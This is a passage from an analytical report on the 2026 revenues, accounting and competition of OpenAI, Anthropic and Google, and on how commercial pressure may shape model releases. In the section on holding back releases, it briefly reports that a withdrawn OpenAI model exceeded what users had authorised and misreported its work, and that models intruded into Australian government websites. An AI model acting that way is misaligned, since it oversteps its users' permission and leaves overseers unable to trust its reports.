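OpenAI has argued for a bigger reduction. In April 2026 its new chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of overstating a $30 billion run rate by $8 billion, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors* reported. But a 17% deduction would remove only about $5 billion. The $8 billion may have come from a different calculation. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, wrote that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its own run rate by switching to gross reporting. Subtracting $8 billion from Anthropic's figure doesn't make the two labs comparable on either a gross or a net basis. A gross comparison requires adding the $8 billion to OpenAI's figure, and a rough net comparison requires subtracting about $5 billion from Anthropic's.

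### How $50 billion became $70 billion

On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the figure turned out to be almost $50 billion. *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that the mistake arose mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic.

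Business Today reports that investors began with an estimate of $40 billion for August and added 70% when OpenAI told them revenue had grown by that much, which gives $68 billion.

The $40 billion estimate and OpenAI's 70% growth figure should not have been combined, because they used different accounting methods and starting dates. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, says investors reached the $40 billion by trying to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. OpenAI's own figures leave out most of what customers pay through cloud companies. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) says the 70% growth ran from the start of the third quarter, in July, so adding it to an August figure counted the growth between July and August twice.

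If annualized revenue grew by 70% to reach $50 billion at the end of September, it was about $29 billion at the start of July. That is consistent with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion annualized, because a growing company should end a quarter somewhat above its average.

It is less clear who made the mistake. The headline of Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, attributes it to the investors, but Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated almost $70 billion at an investor event. The correction also affected chipmakers, and two large funds that hold their shares fell by between 2% and 3% that day.

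The confusion grew the day after the correction, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, as Dina noted. This $70 billion figure was genuine, but it was a forecast, and OpenAI has so far fallen well short of it. The $50 billion run rate at the end of November was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times, which implies an outlook of a little over $60 billion.

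### Did Anthropic overtake OpenAI on schedule?

In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each lab's annualized revenue from the date it first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue was multiplying by 3.4 each year and Anthropic's by about 10. If those rates held, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7 times a year since July 2025, which would move the crossing to December.

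On headline figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI four months earlier than the central estimate and at a much lower level of revenue. Rim reported in *Anthropic’s revenue run rate just topped $30 billion* that Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion in early April, against roughly $24 billion for OpenAI at the end of March. The two companies were close to level at that point on a like-for-like basis. Counting OpenAI's cloud sales in full puts OpenAI slightly ahead, at up to $32 billion, while subtracting partners' fees from Anthropic's figure instead leaves Anthropic barely ahead, at about $25 billion.

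By the second quarter, the choice of accounting method no longer affected which company had more revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. Grossing up OpenAI's figure by $8 billion a year would raise its quarterly total to $8.7 billion, while deducting 17% from Anthropic's would leave $9.6 billion. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI between April and June, somewhat before August but well inside Epoch AI's interval.

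The projection was roughly right partly because its errors offset each other. Anthropic grew faster than its fitted trend, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion seven months later. OpenAI grew more slowly than its trend, and by the end of November its run rate was 2.5 times the $20 billion it had at the start of the year. The companies' own forecasts were less accurate than the trends for Anthropic and more accurate for OpenAI, which had budgeted for growth of about 2.2 times.

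In November 2025, Anthropic expected about $15.2 billion in revenue for 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. It passed that amount by June. Sources later told Reuters that Anthropic's annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026, but investors cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion after a slower third quarter, PYMNTS reported. If Sacra's estimate for October is correct, the lower forecast was out of date within weeks.

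### One surge or several?

Anthropic's growth came partly at OpenAI's expense, so it is a poor guide to overall demand for AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an August newsletter from Epoch AI, therefore combines the two companies' revenue. Their combined annualized revenue roughly tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first seven or eight months of 2026, a pace that would multiply it by 7.5 over a full year.

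You and Bye offered two interpretations. In one, the surge in revenue growth in 2026 was temporary. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for serious work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and businesses rushed to adopt them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused a similar surge at OpenAI, whose revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to about threefold a year. If coding agents follow the same course, growth will slow as the businesses that want them finish adopting them.

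The other reading is that AI revenue consists of a series of such surges. Each new ability, such as completing a large project or doing office work outside programming, would open a new market just as the previous one filled up. Total revenue could then keep multiplying for years even though each surge ended. This growth has a limit, because revenue that tripled every year would equal the whole world economy in about six years. You and Bye used that calculation to argue that either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy, not as a forecast.

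Growth has slowed since they wrote. The two labs' combined revenue rose by 75% from the first quarter to the second and by 48% from the second to the third. Over a full year, the first rate would multiply revenue by about 9 and the second by just under 5. Adding Sacra's estimate for Anthropic to OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $130 billion at the end of October, less than 25% above the August total. The August total is a little doubtful because it includes the $40 billion for OpenAI that investors may have grossed up.

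The slowdown could mean that the surge was temporary, or it could be a pause before another one. One useful sign will be whether sales rise sharply again when models can do a new kind of work. OpenAI's autumn sales are mixed evidence on this. They jumped after it released GPT-6 in September, then levelled off even though GPT-6.2 followed.

### How firm is the revenue?

Anthropic depends heavily on large customers, though less on any single one than before. In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest together supplied about 25%. That share was worth about $8.3 billion. In the third quarter it was down to 21%.

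The number of medium and large accounts below those five is growing fast. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. These customers supplied 74% of the year's revenue, and the rest came from about 40 million smaller customers.

The prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what a company's customers from a year ago spend now with what they spent then, counting those who left as zero. If ten customers spent $1 million each last year, and this year one has left and the other nine spend $10 million each, retention is 900%. Even strong software companies seldom get far above 130%.

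Retention of 900% shows that Anthropic's early customers greatly increased their use of Claude. The figure excludes new customers. Anthropic's total revenue grew about 13-fold over the same year, so existing customers' ninefold increase would account for roughly two-thirds of the total, if the company measures both over the same months. But retention was also high because those customers were spending so little in 2025, when many were still trying the product out. It cannot stay at that level for long, and it doesn't show whether customers will keep spending at the new rate.

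Customers who pay by usage supplied $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied the rest, according to Sacra. Usage revenue rises without any new sale when a customer gives an agent more work, and falls just as easily when the customer gives it less. It also depends directly on prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%.

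At the end of September, Anthropic's contracts guaranteed it $13.8 billion in revenue it had not yet earned, which is less than its revenue for the third quarter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted its customers' freedom to leave at any time with its long-term payments for computing capacity.

Anthropic estimated that customers who were breaking its terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Mint thought these customers probably included other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. If Anthropic enforces its rules more strictly, it will lose some of these sales.

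OpenAI has a broader base of individual users than Anthropic. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Losing one subscriber costs OpenAI almost nothing, whereas one of Anthropic's five largest customers brings in well over $1 billion a year. Advertising in ChatGPT also recently reached $3 billion in annualized revenue.

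### Did Anthropic make a profit in the third quarter?

In October, Anthropic's preliminary figures showed revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which PYMNTS called the company's second straight adjusted profit. The amended prospectus of 2 November revised these figures to $16.96 billion and 15%, but it also showed an operating loss of $567 million.

Anthropic had both an adjusted operating profit and an operating loss because the adjusted figure excludes shares given to staff and non-cash charges for charitable donations. A margin of 15% implies an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, which leaves a gap of roughly $3.1 billion between the two results. About $2 billion of that gap came from a programme under which Anthropic matches donations, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Most of the rest was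 presumably staff shares.

Both results include the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute, which was the main reason the adjusted margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. The adjusted figure is the better guide to whether customers' payments cover the cost of developing and running Claude. But it somewhat overstates the company's profitability, because staff who did not receive shares would want more cash.

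Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of notes it had issued to raise money. The notes convert into shares, so as Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would have to hand over. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Over nine months Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion, while its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash.

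OpenAI's losses come mostly from its operations. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion*. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%. OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15 cents. The two companies may adjust their results differently, but that could hardly explain so wide a gap.

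OpenAI earns more from its customers than it spends to serve them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, rose from 33% to 39% by the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. After research, staff and other costs, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion.

### Why Google and Meta have no comparable figure

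Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion was almost twice Anthropic's, but it includes revenue from chips, office software, ordinary data storage and rented computers (some of them rented by Anthropic), as well as access to Gemini. Any income Gemini produces inside Search is counted as advertising. Meta's revenue came almost entirely from advertising. Better AI may help Meta choose which adverts to show, but its revenue figures don't show how much of its income depends on that.

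When AI is bundled with other products, its revenue is hard for even the company selling it to measure. Suppose Google adds Gemini to an office package and raises the price from $12 to $14 a month. The AI revenue could be the extra $2, or more if some customers would otherwise have left, or less if they would have paid the increase anyway. Google would have to guess what customers would have done without Gemini.

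Adding the companies' revenues together would count some money more than once. When a business buys $100 of Claude through Google Cloud, Anthropic records $100 and Google records its fee, perhaps $16. Anthropic spent about $58 on compute and infrastructure for every $100 of revenue in the third quarter. If all of that went to Google, the two companies would together report $174 of revenue from the customer's $100.

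Epoch AI has so far collected revenue data mainly on "pure-play" companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. For the whole generative AI industry, You and Bye cited the research firm Exponential View's estimate of about $175 billion in annualized revenue in June 2026, with double counting removed. They gave no separate figure for Google or Meta.

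## What do the revenue patterns show about commercial pressure?

A frontier lab signs contracts for computing capacity years before it knows what it will sell. Its revenue depends on how well customers like its newest model, and they can switch to a competitor within days. The lab has to pay for the capacity even if a model is late or disappoints, so it has a reason to release early and cut testing short. There is good evidence that customers move quickly to new models, but much less that the fear of losing them has changed how carefully labs test and release models.

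### Why fixed payments could hurry a release

OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. Spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, that would be more than $180 billion a year, over three and a half times its annualized revenue.

A payment that a lab owes regardless of when it releases a model should not, by itself, change the best release date. Suppose a lab expects $12 billion in sales next quarter if it releases a model now, and $9 billion if it spends the quarter on more testing. Waiting costs $3 billion in sales whether the lab owes its cloud suppliers $10 billion or nothing. The debt matters if the lab cannot cover it from its sales and savings, because waiting could then force it to borrow on bad terms, sell shares cheaply or default.

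Neither large lab is close to that point. OpenAI had over $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, Hindustan Times reported, enough to cover its adjusted operating losses for about three years at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had a similar amount in June, nearly twice what it owes for computing in the year to September 2027. Neither lab seems to have much idle capacity to fill, either. Anthropic told investors that the supply of compute will limit its growth more than demand will, The Indian Express reported. For now, fixed costs probably put pressure on the labs through investors, because both will need to raise more money to meet the later payments, and the terms will depend on how fast they are growing.

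### How quickly customers follow a new model

Ramp, which manages expenses for US businesses, sees what its customers pay each AI developer. Vercel and OpenRouter each run a gateway, a service that lets software send requests to many developers' models, and they record how much customers spend on each model. The table uses Ramp data from Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) and April figures from Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026). Later gateway data come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026).

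| Share of spending | Before | After | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, among companies buying AI for the first time (Ramp) | 50% | over 73% | ten weeks to mid-March |
| Google, all spending (Vercel) | 8% | 21% | March to April |
| OpenAI, all spending (Vercel) | about 4% | 12% | March to April |
| GPT-6 Astra, within spending on OpenAI models (Vercel) | 0 | about a third | two days in September |
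| Google, within spending on Google and Anthropic models (OpenRouter) | about 41% | 51.5% | one week around the end of November |

New models preceded several of these jumps. OpenAI's share on Vercel tripled after it released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Google's gain on OpenRouter followed Gemini 4 Neon. A typical model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026), which drew on Vercel's November report. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* noted Vercel's finding that six in ten teams that changed models also changed labs. Clubic warned that gateway users switch more readily than most, because people choose a gateway to make switching easy.

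Ramp's customers are more ordinary businesses, and they are not locked into one AI supplier either. Ramp (2026) found that 52% of those that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers came from another AI supplier. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, reports that customers have more bargaining power than suppliers in contract negotiations, and that contracts seldom commit them to unusually high spending.

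A lab can keep its customers even as they stop using individual models. According to Vercel, Anthropic received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway every month from December to August, though its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for other labs in July. In August, nine in ten teams using Claude Fable 5 reduced their use of it, but more of them moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

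Vercel's November report then put Anthropic's share at about 32%. If the figures are comparable, Anthropic lost half its share in about two months. But Ramp's customers spent 0.5% more on Anthropic's models in October than in September, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Vercel may have changed what it counts, or a few very large users may have left the gateway.

PitchBook's analyst note on Anthropic (2026) argues that large customers are less likely to switch providers because they have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the systems that test and release their software and check it against regulations. The note estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. Large customers also matter most to revenue, since 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.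 A lab with a weak release probably misses out on new customers and additional work from existing ones well before it loses its largest accounts.

### OpenAI's year of catching up

In March 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic was winning most first-time buyers and that OpenAI was considering moving away from video generators, browsers and devices towards business customers. In April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses that use Ramp, with 34.4% paying for Anthropic's products and 32.3% for OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By June, OpenAI was weighing large price cuts and expected Anthropic to cut its prices too, according to Gokmen's *OpenAI seeks major price cuts to compete with Anthropic* (2026).

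On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and its mid-sized Terra by 20%, but left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*. Customers would have to use Luna five times as much for it to bring in the same revenue. OpenAI said that greater efficiency had paid for part of the reduction. Competition from cheap Chinese models, as well as from Anthropic, also gave it reason to cut.

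On 22 September the two labs released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the promotional rate for GPT-5.6, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). Kharazian called it a price war that was reducing both companies' ability to profit. In Ramp's October data, the average price per million tokens had fallen 21% in a month. At that rate, a lab would have to sell about 27% more tokens each month to keep its revenue steady. Falling prices may therefore make delay more costly than fixed contracts do, because a lab without a new model earns less and less from its existing ones.

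Customers were still willing to pay more for a better model when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it accounted for 7.7% of spending on Vercel's gateway in its first 12 days there. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released two days earlier at the same price, accounted for 3.7%. Hindustan Times reported a surge in OpenAI's sales after Astra's launch.

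However, GPT-6 cannot explain all of OpenAI's growth that quarter, because much of it must have come before the model went on sale. The company's annualized revenue rose from about $29 billion at the start of July to $50 billion at the end of September. If it had stayed at $29 billion until GPT-6 appeared and then climbed steadily, the quarter's revenue would have been about $8 billion. OpenAI took in about $10 billion, which is what a steady rise over all three months would produce.

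The explanation for the stall that followed fits the dates even less well. People familiar with OpenAI's finances told reporters that its revenue had stopped growing largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. But revenue had been flat since the end of September, and Clubic still described GPT-6.2 as imminent in the week of 9 November, so its mid-November release cannot explain why revenue was flat in October.

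Several other things could have held back OpenAI's sales that month. Customers could try Opus 5.5, prices had fallen, and OpenAI had cancelled the model it planned to release in October. Demand was also weak across the market. Ramp recorded almost no growth in spending on tokens in August and September, then a 2.1% rise for OpenAI in October. Earlier in the year, Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had capped employees' use of AI or steered them to cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*.

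At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $12 billion below its internal outlook for the quarter, or $1 billion a month, though December could still narrow the gap. Investors grew more worried about its finances, and OpenAI reduced both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking. It could still raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, well above its previous valuation of $852 billion.

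OpenAI also plans to show advertising to more ChatGPT users. It started selling advertisements this year, and they now bring in about 6% of annualized revenue. More than nine in ten weekly users pay nothing, and advertising earns OpenAI roughly $3 a year for each of them. This income depends more on how many people use ChatGPT than on which lab has the best model, so it should make a weak release less damaging. Advertising is poor evidence of commercial pressure, though, because a company with a billion non-paying users would have good reason to sell it even without computing contracts.

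### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made much the same argument about its own business in the draft prospectus that The Indian Express described. It said that new models drive usage and revenue, so it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It added that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

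Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and about 80 of the draft's 261 pages of main text covered risks. A warning that safety research competes for resources does not show that it has received less as a result. The statement about releases deserves more weight because Anthropic's sales support it. Zvi Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which many users disliked, and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Revenue still grew by nearly half that quarter.

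Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. It has said that in a sample week in July, safety received 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that AI systems used to do research themselves. If Anthropic doubled the 6%, compute for all other research would fall from 94% to 88% of the total, a meaningful cut of about one-sixteenth. A growing company could make up the lost compute fairly quickly by adding capacity, but skilled researchers may be harder to find.

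Anthropic's usage rules create a similar conflict, because the company keeps earning revenue from customers while it investigates them for suspected violations, according to The Indian Express (2026).

### The price of holding back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, a day before its developer conference. The Irish Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. A company under heavy commercial pressure might have released such a model and fixed it later.

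OpenAI was in a good position to wait. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, two cheaper models had come out the week before, and the company said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. If the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its internal outlook opened steadily over October and November, revenue for those two months was about $1 billion below the outlook. The absence of GPT-6.1 can explain only part of that shortfall, and perhaps none of it if OpenAI set the outlook after the withdrawal.

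Releasing the model might have cost OpenAI more than withdrawing it. In the same week, OpenAI apologised for its models' intrusion into Australian government websites, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). An agent that misreports its work is also a bad product. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI would give up a planned release, but its legal and commercial interests favoured the same decision as safety did.

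Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The company warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, but didn't estimate the cost. Sacra's figures allow a rough estimate, since they show Anthropic's annualized revenue rising by about $5 billion a month between July and October. If the delay pushed all of that growth back by a month, revenue would be about $400 million lower in each later month, or $5 billion lower over a year. That is about 4% of the cash and securities Anthropic held in June.

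The true cost could be lower, since Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter and could have used the spare chips to serve customers. It could also be much higher if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. Safety and profit partly coincided here too, because a thief who copied the model could run it without paying Anthropic.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at breaking into software, according to a Fortune report cited by the blog anintent. The decision had no obvious effect on Anthropic's sales. The company overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers that month, and its revenue grew 144% in the second quarter. Releasing Mythos might have brought in more, but Anthropic was already selling all it could with the models it had already released.

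Fast growth seems to make restraint easier. Anthropic withheld Mythos during its fastest quarter of the year, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 at the end of a quarter in which its revenue had grown by nearly half. But growth also brings larger obligations. Anthropic signed larger computing contracts as its sales rose, and its current revenue could not cover the payments due from late 2027. A delay that costs little today could be much harder to bear if growth slows after the company has committed to spending that depends on it.

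Outsiders also hear about restraint more often than about its absence, because a company has reason to publicise that it withdrew a model for safety but no reason to disclose that it released one despite doubts.

### Pressure on integrated firms

Customers treat integrated firms' models much as they treat the labs' models. Use of Google's models on OpenRouter rose as soon as it had a new one, and the share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceX's AI division rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. But Google loses less than a lab does when customers leave, because it can still rent out its computers.

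Google has more to fear from a change in how people look for information, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could take away some of the searches that carry its advertising. The damage is hard to see so far, since clicks on Google's advertisements grew 8% in the third quarter, as Rijo reported, and ChatGPT's advertising brings in only about $0.75 billion a quarter. The threat may give Google conflicting incentives. It has to improve Gemini before users leave, but it has less to gain than a newcomer from a product that replaces its own profitable searches, which economists call the replacement effect.

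The need to earn a return on capital spending is a slower source of pressure. If everything Alphabet bought in the third quarter for $51.4 billion lasts six years, it would add about $2.1 billion to costs in each following quarter. A full year of spending at that rate would add about $8.6 billion a quarter, a fifth of Alphabet's current operating profit. Buildings last longer than six years, so the real figure is somewhat lower. A single weak Gemini release would barely affect Alphabet's accounts, but its margins will shrink over several years if AI revenue does not keep up with these costs.

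Share prices react faster, but they are a poor measure of how investors judge a firm's AI. Kharazian attributed a November fall in SpaceX's shares to the US election results and noted that the company's AI sales were growing quickly. Profits can also mislead. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing Fortune, reports that about half of Google's and Amazon's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their stakes in Anthropic. Both firms can therefore report higher profits when a competitor does well, which may ease the pressure on their own model teams.

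Since its listing, Anthropic has faced pressure from stock market investors as well as customers. Its shares fell below the offer price soon after trading began, then rose to 45% above it.

### Telling pressure from ordinary success

Sales in any industry depend on how good the products are, so OpenAI's revenue could have risen and stalled as it did without making anyone at the company less careful. Evidence of commercial pressure has to come from decisions that a company would have made differently with more money or less competition.

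| Evidence | Pattern under ordinary competition | Pattern under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Varies with how risky the model is | Shrinks after a competitor's launch or a missed sales target |
| Price cuts | Match savings in computing, so margins hold | Go beyond those savings, so margins fall |
| Models with known faults | The company holds them back in good and bad quarters | The company holds them back only while sales are strong |
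| Fixed payments | Similar products come out at similar speeds, whatever the developer owes | Developers with large payments due soon release earlier |

Outsiders can check prices most easily. OpenAI's gross margin was rising in early 2026, before it cut prices, so its margin for the second half of the year should show whether efficiency gains offset the cuts. Anthropic's margin is less useful for now because the extra compute the company bought in the third quarter reduced it more than price cuts did.

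Testing time is harder to compare because companies seldom publish it. The releases of 22 September look like a race, even though both labs had called earlier that month for slower development of the most advanced models. But Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date, and outside groups also evaluated it. Neither lab's new models were a major step up in capability, as Nolan pointed out, so releasing them did not directly contradict the labs' call for slower development.

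Isolating the effect of fixed payments would require comparing developers with similar models and very different debts. Google and OpenAI come closest, but they also differ in leadership, products and access to chips. No lab is yet publicly known to have withheld a finished model while its sales were flat. OpenAI may become the first if its revenue stays at the November level and the next model it tests has faults like those of GPT-6.1.

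## Which kind of developer releases faster?

Between July 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each improved on their own best model about twice as often as Google, Meta or xAI did. There is no such gap among developers in China, and Google releases models nearly as often as the labs do if smaller models are included. An integrated firm's older business may give it a reason to delay a new product or to release it sooner, and economists have argued since the 1960s about which effect is stronger.

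### What a firm loses by replacing its own product

Suppose a firm earns 100 from search and could launch a product worth 120 that would replace its search business. The firm would gain only 20 from the launch, because it would lose the 100 from search. An entrant with no search business would gain the full 120. If the product cost 50 to develop, only the entrant would build it. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and the incumbent's weaker incentive became known as the replacement effect.

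Arrow assumed that the incumbent was safe from competition, even in the new product. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered what happens if a rival could launch that product first. Suppose the rival's launch would leave the search firm with 30 and earn the rival 70. By launching first, the search firm would have 120 instead of 30, a gain of 90, while the rival would gain only 70. The incumbent should now have the stronger incentive to launch first.

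In general, let M be the incumbent's profit if it launches first, and let D₁ and D₂ be the incumbent's and the rival's profits if the rival launches first. Launching first gains the incumbent M − D₁ and the rival D₂, so the incumbent gains more whenever M is larger than D₁ + D₂. That is usually true, because competition lowers the total profit in a market. The exception is a product so good that it makes search worthless. The incumbent would then earn nothing if it lost, and both firms would gain 120 by launching first.

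*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) lists the strict assumptions behind this result. For example, the firm that spends most on research must be almost certain to win a patent, and the patent must keep everyone else out of the new market. Neither assumption holds for chatbots, because several companies can train similar models and launching first does not stop the others. An early launch may win loyal users, but it cannot protect the old business in the way the 1982 model requires.

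Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in 1983 that invention is uncertain. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its 100 and the challenger earns nothing, so the incumbent loses less by waiting. She showed that the incumbent therefore invests less than a challenger if the new product would make the old one obsolete. Gilbert noted that the incumbent may still invest more if the old product remains a close substitute.

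Arrow was also writing about cheaper ways to make an existing product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking can reverse for new products, because a monopolist can sell both the old product and the new one. Google similarly shows AI answers on a results page that also carries advertising. In 2025, Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* called chatbots disruptive to Search, but suggested that this approach could make AI an improvement to Search instead.

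Reputation can strengthen the replacement effect. In the example, a one-in-five chance of a scandal costing 100 would cancel the incumbent's gain of 20. An entrant facing the same risk would still expect to gain 100, and a little-known company usually has less to lose from a scandal.

Large firms also have more people who can delay a launch. Lawyers, security staff and the managers of existing products may each want changes. If five teams review a finished model one after another and each takes two weeks, they delay its release by ten weeks. Some of those reviews will catch faults, so the delay is sometimes worthwhile.

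### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021 and a second version a year later. People outside the company could use the model only through a restricted test app. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved staff onto AI products. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told employees that Google had to be more cautious than a startup because a mistake would do more damage to its reputation.

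On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and on 21 March it opened Bard to the public, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Given that speed, technology was probably not the main obstacle in the 18 months before ChatGPT. The sequence fits both theories, since Google behaved like Arrow's secure monopolist until ChatGPT appeared and like Gilbert and Newbery's threatened monopolist afterwards. But Dean's worry about reputation would also explain the earlier caution, and it proved justified when Bard made a factual error in its launch advertising and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

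In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind. The two groups had been developing separate language models. The merger put Demis Hassabis in charge of deciding which models to train, but did not immediately give him control over products. In 2024 Google moved its responsible-AI teams and then the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. Hassabis then oversaw the people who built a model, many of those who reviewed it, and those who ran the chatbot. This should have made it faster to release a model in the Gemini app. The executives in charge of Search and the office software presumably still had to agree before the same model could be added to their products.

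Google caught up with the labs slowly after the merger. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this index, Google first passed the original GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released it, and first took the overall lead in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google led again with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, then fell behind. In May 2026 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but Google never released it, according to BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap*. Hassabis stepped down as head of the division in August and is now its chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said Google "took a little bit of a step back" and concentrated on its faster, less powerful Flash models.

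Google first released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, more than ten months after Gemini 3 Pro, and widened access on 13 October, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Two weeks later it announced a stronger model, Carbon. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that Carbon scored 59 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Carbon became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Neon followed eight days later, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.

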